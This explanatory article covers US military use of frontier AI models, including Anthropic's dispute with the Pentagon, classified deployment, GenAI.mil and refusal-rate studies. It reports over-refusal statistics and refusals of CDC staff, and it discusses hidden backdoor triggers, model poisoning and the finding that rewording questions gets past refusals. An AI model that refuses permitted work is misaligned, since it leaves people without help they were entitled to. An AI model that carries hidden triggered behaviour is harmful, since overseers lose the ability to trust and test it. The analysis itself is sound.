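# Military use of frontier AI models and the competition among developers for defence customers

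## Background: military networks, AI models and the first trials

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use versions of the same AI models that companies sell to businesses and the public. They use them for tasks ranging from writing award citations to analysing intelligence and supporting military operations. Some of this work takes place on classified networks, under contract terms not offered to ordinary customers. The public record is fullest for the United States, whose defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, in 2024. By February 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) were publicly disputing which uses the company could forbid. Anthropic sued in March, and much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the court filings.

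### Models and agents

A large language model is a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text until it can answer, continue or rewrite whatever a user types in, which is called the prompt. The model draws each answer from a range of probable ones rather than following fixed rules, as Anthropic explains in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), so the same prompt can produce two different answers, and either may be wrong. A falsehood that the model states confidently is called a hallucination. Military buyers are used to equipment that does the same thing every time, and many of the difficulties described below come from this mismatch.

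A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The Claude 3 family, for example, was part of the frontier in 2024 but is now long out of date.

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps with little supervision. A chatbot asked about activity at a foreign port writes a paragraph, while an agent could search the databases, run code to compare this month's ship movements with last month's, write the report and send it. Nobody has to approve each step, which makes agents attractive but also worrying. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), recorded as undisputed that models can depart from the aims of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts as an agent.

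### Four kinds of military task

It helps to separate document work, analysis, planning, and the control of weapons or cyber tools, because a mistake does different damage in each.

In document work, the model summarises, drafts and helps with computer code, and someone normally reads the result before anyone acts on it. In analysis, it searches intelligence reports or other data for patterns or warnings, and its findings become part of what commanders believe. In planning, it proposes courses of action and a staff officer chooses among them. In control, its output directly steers or fires a weapon, or breaks into an adversary's network. Cyber work does not always count as control, since a model may write the intrusion code and leave a person to launch it.

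Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, expected frontier models to be used for intelligence analysis and operational plans. Shanahan told DefenseScoop for the article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that only some uses would be life-or-death, though errors in the others would still have serious consequences. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, doubted that the seemingly harmless uses are harmless. Khlaaf argued that administrative output feeds into later decisions, so small errors could accumulate and reach an intelligence assessment. Khlaaf gave no measured case of this, but it is a fair argument against treating the four kinds of use as separate, because a summary that drops a caveat can end up in a plan.

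### Classified networks and the developer's reach

American officials mark information secret if its release could do serious damage to national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files or technical data about equipment, is not classified, but law or policy still protects it. All other material is simply unclassified. The Defense Department runs separate networks for these categories. Its staff do everyday work, including work with controlled information, on the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network (NIPRNet). Secret material goes on the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), and top secret material goes on more highly classified networks. The Department uses a similar scale for cloud services, called Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified data, and level 6 covers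 secret data.

Language models strain this system because they are good at pulling scattered facts together, and facts that are harmless on their own can be secret when combined. Officials call this problem classification by aggregation. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, listed it as an open research problem.

Secrecy also limits what the developer can do. When someone uses an ordinary commercial chatbot, the prompt travels over the internet to a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and the model runs there. This lets the developer keep records, screen requests, close an account or replace the model quickly. The developer can't do any of this on a classified network, which has no connection to the internet. It supplies a copy of the model, which runs on machines inside the network, and the prompts stay there too.

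The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Defense Department or its contractor has installed it. An installed model does not learn or drift by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new one, which the cloud provider and the Department test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. In March 2026, the Department argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The California court noted that the government had backed away from its argument by August.

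This leaves a developer with two ways to influence military use: training the model beforehand to decline certain requests, and writing limits into the contract. The contractual limits depend on the customer's good faith, because Anthropic cannot enforce them by technical means or directly see whether the military keeps to them.

Isolation stops the developer from interfering with a model after delivery, but it does not remove problems already in the model. Khlaaf raised the possibility of "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that appear only under particular conditions. Protection against them depends on how well the model is tested before installation.

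### Who buys

The Army, the Air Force and the other services have all built or bought their own tools, so the Defense Department does not act as a single customer. The Department set up a central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), in June 2022 to spread AI across the whole organisation, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Devotes Resources to Responsible Adoption of Generative AI* (2023). The CDAO absorbed several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Shanahan had led from 2018.

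The CDAO signs the large agreements with developers, and in July 2025 it awarded one each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million apiece. It also pays to expand projects that a single military branch has started. In June 2025 it gave the contractor Ask Sage $10 million to open an Army chat service to the combatant commands, which direct American forces by region or function (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*, 2025).

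The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is responsible for technology strategy and prototypes. Between December 2025 and March 2026, he exchanged emails and draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His office was arguing over what Anthropic's next agreement should allow, while a different office had awarded the earlier one.

### Project Maven and Google

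The argument over what a supplier may refuse predates language models. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work gave the new team the narrow first task of supplying software to spot and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. Drones over Iraq and Syria were sending back more video than analysts could watch.

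Project Maven used computer vision, a much more limited technology than a frontier model. Its algorithms could only recognise the kinds of object that people had labelled for them in advance. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who led the team, spoke of 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he also promised that "AI will not be selecting a target" any time soon. The tools were in use against the Islamic State within months, whereas most defence programmes need years or decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

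In September 2017, Google had signed an 18-month contract to supply AI for the project. When its staff found out, more than 4,000 of them signed a letter demanding that the company cancel, and at least a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. In the letter, which Trope reprints in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the staff replied that once the technology had been delivered, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. Their argument about control after delivery applies more strongly to a general-purpose model on a sealed network than to an object detector.

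On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that there would be no follow-on contract, as Fortune reported in *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google let the existing Maven contract run to its end in March 2019, though people often describe the decision as pulling out. Trope, a lawyer, doubts that the company had much choice, because federal contracts commonly oblige a supplier to keep working through a dispute, and a supplier that stops damages its record for future bids. This is an inference, since the contract is not public. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ruled out AI for weapons but said that the company would go on working with the military in many other areas. The Pentagon of that period accepted suppliers that declined some kinds of work, and within three years Google had contracts to find corrosion on Navy ships from drone pictures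 and to support Air Force maintenance, as well as a share of a large CIA cloud contract.

Maven continued without Google. Its name is still used for the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence, finds targets and helps plan operations.

### The trials of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Department's first organised response came the following summer. On 10 August 2023 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, created Task Force Lima under the CDAO with the memo *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023). The task force was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By November Hicks was citing more than 180 possible uses, including summarising text and debugging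 software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Launches New NIPRGPT Generative AI Tool*.

Meanwhile, the services built their own chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) opened NIPRGPT, named after the unclassified network it ran on, on 10 June 2024. AFRL's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024) describes it as an "experimental bridge" that let staff practise while commercial products went through security approval. Five months later, staff mainly used it to summarise and draft documents and to help with code. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, called it a research experiment and said she hoped commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. The laboratory was short of computing power.

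The Army's equivalent was CamoGPT. A small team at the Army's AI Integration Center began work on it in autumn 2023 and first deployed it in spring 2024, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*. The team hosted open models, which anyone may download and run, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, rather than training its own. By August 2025 CamoGPT had 75,000 users.

The best evidence of how people used these tools is the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), a notice to all Marines dated 21 October 2024. It lists CamoGPT for writing up awards, summarising reports and drafting weekly situation reports, and NIPRGPT for complex emails, policy papers and code. Users had to check everything, because the tools could give "misleading, inaccurate, or entirely incorrect results". The notice also lists CamoGPT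 as available on the secret network, so a language model was already running there, for much the same document work.

The Army was also trying a commercial route. Ask Sage (2024), whose software gives users access to language models, announced on 10 September that it had gone live on the Army's cloud with 400 new accounts. The company called the Army the first service to adopt generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's launch three months earlier. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the Army introduced a larger service on the same software the following May and planned to put it on SIPRNet and more highly classified networks too. This was the service that the CDAO then paid to extend.

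Task Force Lima finished in December 2024 by recommending its own closure. It had found many uses worth trying, but getting any past the pilot stage was difficult. Even the most advanced pilots lacked computing power. Purchasing rules written for hardware were a poor fit for software that changes every few months, and network approvals moved more slowly than the technology. The task force also wanted the Department to expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT quickly, because staff without an approved chatbot might type sensitive material into a public one. After sixteen months, the Department could say that its staff wanted these tools, but not yet how well the tools worked. The task force's published summary contains no error rates or estimate of time saved.

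### Claude reaches the agencies

In June 2024 Anthropic put two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, on the Amazon marketplace that serves American intelligence agencies. At the same time, it loosened its usage policy, the contractual list of forbidden uses, for selected government customers. These customers could use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or warning of possible military action. The bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations stayed in place, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*.

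Anthropic reached the military's secret systems through a contractor, Palantir. On 7 November 2024 the two companies announced that Claude had become available earlier that month inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment approved for Impact Level 6. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. CamoGPT had reached SIPRNet some weeks before Claude became available through Palantir, but this does not contradict Amodei's claim because the Army deployed CamoGPT itself.

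Neither side in the lawsuit disputes that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. How they used it in the first months is much less clear. The November announcement lists intended tasks: processing large amounts of data, finding patterns, reviewing documents, and helping officials decide under time pressure. These tasks go beyond the document work done with the chatbots and include analysis. The result that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited, however, came from a civilian customer, an American insurer that had used 78 agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

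## How a commercial model is approved, installed and adapted

Claude reached secret systems in November 2024 inside software that already had permission to run there. Several bodies have to approve a model before it gets that far, and they check different things. The fullest public account of the process is the order that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026 in Anthropic's lawsuit. Most of the technical facts in the order come from declarations by two Anthropic executives, the chief science officer and the head of public sector. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the government produced nothing to contradict them and relied on one of the declarations in its own argument about how the Defense Department tests models.

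### Clearing the company and the cloud service

A company that wants to work on classified projects needs a facility security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Defense Department that vets contractors, granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month examination. The clearance applies to the company and is not an approval of Claude. The agency granted it even though Anthropic's terms for military customers at the time banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

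The cloud service needs its own approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the government's common scheme for checking cloud services, so that each agency does not start from scratch. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest grades for unclassified and controlled unclassified information.

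The dates look out of order because Claude had been available at Impact Level 6, the grade for secret data, seven months earlier. The approval at that level probably belonged to the environment Palantir ran on Amazon's cloud, and covered Claude because it ran there. Much of what an integrator offers is a way for a developer with a good model but no accredited systems to reach a secret network without first building its own.

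FedRAMP and the Impact Levels cover data security. Assessors check who can log in, how the provider stores and encrypts information, and whether it would detect an intruder. A model that invents a ship's position could pass all of these checks, so somebody also has to test the model itself.

### Delivery, testing and replacement

Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract, and others do most of the installation. The Department has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Amodei has written that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers.

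Before anyone uses a new Claude model operationally, the cloud providers and the Department run security tests and their own evaluations. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, including the Department's intended uses, and compare its answers with baselines and with what people produced. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and evaluations, and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

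That gives the customer a check that does not depend on the supplier's word. Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the check is, because the district court described the method without giving any scores or a pass mark.

An installed model does not change as people use it. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software to run it. Training sets the weights, and answering a prompt uses them without changing them. An analyst can paste in this morning's reports and the model will draw on them for its answer, but nothing from the reports stays in the weights.

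For the same reason, Anthropic cannot send out a patch. A supplier of ordinary software can correct the faulty lines and leave the others alone, but a model's weights contain no separate line for a particular fact or behaviour. Even a small correction therefore requires a whole new model and a new round of tests.

The network's isolation, which keeps Anthropic from seeing prompts or shutting Claude down, also makes it harder to find the model's faults, which is a disadvantage for both sides. A developer normally learns from its records where a model goes wrong, but on a classified network it hears only what the customer chooses to pass on. Anthropic's head of public sector declared that, outside the argument over usage limits, the company had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. This is weak evidence that Claude works well, since the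 people who know most about its failures on classified networks are not free to publish them.

### What remains of Claude's safeguards

Commercial Claude has three protections. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which includes declining some requests. Separate safeguards monitor traffic in real time for activity Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene. Customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits applications Claude was not developed for or is not ready for.

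Training is the protection that survives best on a classified network, because its effects are in the weights installed there. However, Anthropic can train a government version to refuse fewer requests than the commercial one. Risk scoring is the only live safeguard that remains, and the court did not record who, if anyone, reads the scores.

The usage policy still applies, but with fewer restrictions. By January 2026, the policy for the Department's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. This was considerably looser than in June 2024, when Anthropic kept its ban on malicious cyber operations even for selected government customers. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout.

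If an officer asks Claude Gov for help with something the contract forbids, only the model's training can stop it from helping, unless the Department's own rules or staff intervene. Training is an imprecise safeguard because the model has little to go on besides the text it is given. It can't check whether a list of names came from a court-approved investigation of foreign agents or from a broad search of ordinary Americans' records.

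### Hidden behaviour and later versions

The Pentagon worried that this arrangement gave Anthropic too much control. In a four-page memo dated 2 March 2026, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases or backdoors inside what he called a black box under a hostile party's control.

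Two of these worries do not fit how an installed model works. Static weights do not drift, and the district court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, Michael dropped this claim in a second declaration and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that the Department's true concern was that Anthropic would "poison" a future version, not real-time access.

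The government made a much better argument, close to Khlaaf's point about sleeper agents, when it argued that Anthropic might hide a behaviour in its model to impose its own moral judgements, whatever the contract allowed. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do, so a developer could hide a behaviour by training the model to show it only in circumstances that testers were unlikely to reproduce, such as a prompt containing a particular place name and date.

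The record gave little support to the idea that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. The Department had begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. They offered no evidence that existing tests would miss a planted vulnerability, and they accepted that the Department decides when to install a new version. They also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, the Department would face the same technical problem with a rival's model, though it would have to trust a different company.

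The government failed to show that the tests were inadequate, which was enough to decide that part of the case, but nobody showed that the tests would catch a trigger the testers had not thought of. Hidden behaviour is a reasonable worry about frontier models in general, but a much weaker reason to single out one developer.

A federal appeals court in Washington gave more weight to future versions of Claude when it upheld a separate exclusion of the model, under a different law, on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, and the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The majority also said the Department could not be expected to use systems "trapped in amber". On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was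 still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The judges were right that the Department's freedom to turn down a new version is worth less than it sounds. A military that keeps its old model has one it has tested and knows, but that model falls further behind newer ones every few months. To keep up, the Department has to go back to the developer, and the same applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

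### Why models refuse military questions

In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident as one reason the government had lost trust in the company, but the district court found no sign that the agency itself had suspected malice or even carelessness.

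Developers train their models to decline requests that could help someone cause serious harm, but whether a model declines depends mostly on how the request is worded. A disease specialist asking how a pathogen spreads can sound like someone planning to release it. Soldiers have this problem more often because violence, explosives and terrorist methods are part of their ordinary work. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper on a military model that runs on small local machines, says that models refuse requests that can appear harmful or ill-intentioned, and that this interpretation may well be correct for an everyday consumer.

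The company behind that model, EdgeRunner AI, has since tried to measure the problem. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 questions written without AI help by US Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The researchers wanted realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse.

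They put the questions to 31 public models. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". Where it found one, another AI model judged whether the response was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank responses separately, because these probably came from filters around the model and would be easier to remove. They compared three judging models, and any two agreed at least 98.6 per cent of the time.

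The results for some of the models, as percentages of the veterans' questions, were as follows.

| Model (developer) | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
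| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT 4.1 (OpenAI) | 12.5 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A Chinese model answered most often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about eleven times as many questions as GPT 5.2, even though Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over restrictions and OpenAI reached an agreement. The questions a company's commercial model will answer are evidently a poor guide to the terms the company will accept in a contract. However, these were the public versions, and the companies could train special ones for the military.

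Small changes made a large difference to how many questions a model answered. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 per cent when it replied directly, but only 16.6 per cent when it reasoned first. FitzGerald and colleagues also had three AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and nearly every model they tested answered a larger share of these than of the originals. Command R+'s share rose from 17.5 to 69.3 per cent. The test results therefore depend partly on phrasing, and an officer who gets a refusal may well get an answer by rewording the question.

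EdgeRunner's experience suggests that training a model on military tasks is not enough to stop it refusing military questions. The company built its 20B model by further training one of OpenAI's open models on such tasks, but the new model still refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions, almost exactly the same rate as the original. Another EdgeRunner model, built on one from Mistral, refused 33.8 per cent.

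The veterans chose questions that they expected models to refuse, so high refusal rates were likely, and the figures do not measure how often a model would refuse a soldier in a normal week. EdgeRunner also sells military models, which gives it a commercial reason to show that general-purpose ones are unsuitable. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), which asked models about military law and doctrine, found almost the opposite. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7 per cent of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1 per cent. The difference in questions probably explains most of the gap. Asking what the rules permit sounds like study, whereas the veterans were trying to find requests that sound dangerous. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to be on the highest-stakes questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees, so a low average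 could hide refusals when an answer matters most. Neither paper tested Claude Gov, the Claude model that the military uses, so neither gives its refusal rate.

People also disagree about whether fewer refusals are always better. FitzGerald and colleagues think that closed military models should refuse nothing. They argue that a model must not turn down a legitimate question, because military action is inherently violent and troops may need an answer quickly and in danger. But "legitimate" is hard to define, and their refusal test records whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or whether a careful officer would have wanted one. A model that never refuses will also help with an unlawful order. Commanders and military lawyers are supposed to stop such orders, and they know far more about the situation than the model does. However, on a network where the developer can see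 nothing, a refusal is the only objection that can come from the developer's side.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon has asked at least one developer for a model that seldom refuses requests. A contract document that the Department released in a freedom of information lawsuit lists what OpenAI was to deliver under P00003, an expanded version of its 2025 prototype agreement. The list includes "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security work, which "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* published the wording in September 2026. A separate document, signed by both sides, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number on 6 February 2026.

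OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Department. He said OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Department had agreed to remove it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document makes this harder to settle. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When it checked, a Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. Neither the government nor OpenAI had produced it when the article appeared. The agreement OpenAI signed on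 27 February for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but the Department blacked out all of its text.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since contracts go through drafts and offices sometimes release the wrong file. Outsiders cannot confirm it without the executed text. Even if the account is true, the Department wrote the phrase and wanted it in the contract.

What the Department meant by it is also uncertain. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could have meant something milder. OpenAI's commercial GPT 5.2 refused 95 per cent of the veterans' questions, and a customer who met that many refusals might simply want a model that answers ordinary military requests. The released pages do not describe the requests the Department had in mind or specify how few refusals would count as minimal.

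## Office work on unclassified networks

The Defense Department's most widely used AI service is GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives staff commercial frontier models for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. In a launch message, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected every member of the Department to log in and start using it immediately. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that people in one Army office wondered whether an adversary had hacked them.

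### Access, data and models

About 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can log in to GenAI.mil. They may enter controlled unclassified information because the portal's tools are approved for Impact Level 5, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). They can therefore enter a draft contract or a maintenance record, but not classified information.

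At launch the Pentagon also prohibited uploading personal data, but staff told DefenseScoop that people were using the portal for performance reviews and award packages. A performance review would probably include some personal data unless the writer removed the names first. Several service members wanted to know who could see their prompts and whether the supplier would train models on them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026) that OpenAI's military version keeps data inside its own environment and does not use them for training.

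Adding a model to the portal takes months. Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled information began in February 2026, OpenAI hoped to deliver it in early July, and staff got it on 31 August. A former defence official who had helped with such tests described the process in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Department's networks, builds a separate environment, finds the computing power and tracks users and their security conditions. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

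Grok for Government, supplied under the name Starshield AI, arrived on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok all answer questions in a chat window. Gemini can also search the web and write longer research reports, ChatGPT Mil lets users group files into projects and build custom versions for repeated jobs, and Grok offers a choice between fast answers and slower reasoning. One defence official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working on text. In the same article, officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.

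### How many people use it

The Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that GenAI.mil had passed one million "unique users" after two months. By then the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had adopted it as their main AI tool. The Navy had made it mandatory and the Air Force was closing NIPRGPT, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026). The count reached 1.5 million in June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it was almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

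A unique user is normally anyone who has used a service at least once, so the count doesn't distinguish people who tried the portal once from those who use it regularly. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs GenAI.mil, blurred this distinction in June when he said that one and a half million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) then reported 1.5 million daily users.

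Michael's deputy, James Mazol, has since given a much lower figure. He said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day", according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The volume of prompts also suggests lighter use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a Pentagon post saying that 1.3 million users had sent just over 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts each in more than five months, or roughly two a week. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have reached 57 million in under eight weeks.

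The baseline for the portal's growth is also unreliable. Michael said there were only 80,000 AI users in December, which Constantin took to be the portal's figure at launch. Mazol used the same number for people already using the military's homemade tools when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. Even for those tools, 80,000 looks low by December, since CamoGPT alone had nearly that many users in August. The figure also leaves out people using public chatbots at work, as some troops admitted doing. Some of the portal's growth therefore comes from people who changed tools.

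Mazol put the number of people who had ever used the portal at 1.7 million. Two days later, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported another official figure, which conflicts with his because one week's users cannot outnumber all users to date. Mazol's figure matches the July count, so it may have been out of date, and ChatGPT's arrival could have brought in many new users. The higher figure might also count a person once for each model they open.

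### A report to Congress, from prompt to checked document

Much of the work, such as writing emails, memos, award packages and orders, resembles what people did with the earlier chatbots. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop about writing whole standard operating procedures by giving the model an outline and the purpose of each one. The drafts covered points the corporal had not considered but needed fact-checking. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans got acceptable ones, but they lacked military terminology and contained some "AI slop". Since late June, staff have also used the portal to search more than 50,000 defence policy documents, which previously required a separate search engine, according to CDAO (2026).

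Officials' favourite example is writing reports to Congress. Lawmakers require the Department to report regularly on many subjects, and compiling the material takes a lot of staff time. Michael said staff could load the material into the portal and finish a report in five hours instead of 200.

Suppose an office must send Congress its yearly report on the condition of barracks. A staff officer opens Gemini and uploads last year's report, the law that requires it and this year's inspection results, after checking that none of the files contains classified or personal information. In the prompt, the officer lists the questions that the law requires the report to answer, and tells the model to name the source file for every figure and mark any question that can't be answered from the files. The portal then uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the files for relevant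 passages and adds them to the prompt. Including those passages makes the model less likely to invent a number in its draft.

The model can copy last year's number or attribute one base's leaking roofs to another, so the officer has to compare each figure with the inspection results. The officer also rereads the law to check that the draft hasn't skipped a question, and restores any caveats the model dropped. Somebody should also check whether the unclassified figures in the finished tables become classified when combined. The report then needs the same review as one that a person drafted.

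Most of the remaining time goes into this checking. Someone who receives a finished draft has to find out where the figures came from, which they would already know if they had compiled the report by hand. Five hours is not long to verify a document that used to take 200 hours to write, and Michael did not say how much of the five was for checking.

Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's office, described a case in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). A team that had lost staff still owed Congress a report, and Glassman told its members to use the portal and do their best. About a week later they called the result their best report in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with the earlier ones. Using AI to make up for missing staff also carries a risk, because the people who left may have been the ones who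 would have noticed a mistake.

### Web sources and training

Gemini on the portal can draw on web pages as well as uploaded files, so users have to decide whether to use the web. The CDAO said that drawing on web pages "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". A defence official who knew the older tools told DefenseScoop that having web access on by default was "catastrophic for accuracy", since the older tools relied on documents that somebody had chosen for the purpose.

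A model that looks something up has less need to guess, and Gemini reportedly marks the passages it takes from the web, so readers can check them. But an old news article about barracks is a worse source than this year's inspection results, even when it is clearly cited. Users can switch the web material off, but the official's more practical complaint was that most users had little experience of AI and no training, and would not know the setting existed.

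Training has lagged far behind access. The Department offered free sessions from the start, but a week after the launch users said they had received no formal training or full guidance. By May it had trained more than 30,000 people, about one in forty of the 1.2 million users at the time, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, submitted to a House subcommittee. In June 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. In December 2026, a year after Hegseth told everyone to use the portal, the Department was still creating a mandatory "very basic" course, Graham reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (2026).

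Michael played down the risk by comparing the portal to a web browser, which staff could also misuse and for which the Department also has rules. The comparison holds for forbidden searches but not for mistakes, because a browser displays what somebody else wrote, whereas an office issues the text that Gemini drafts under its own name.

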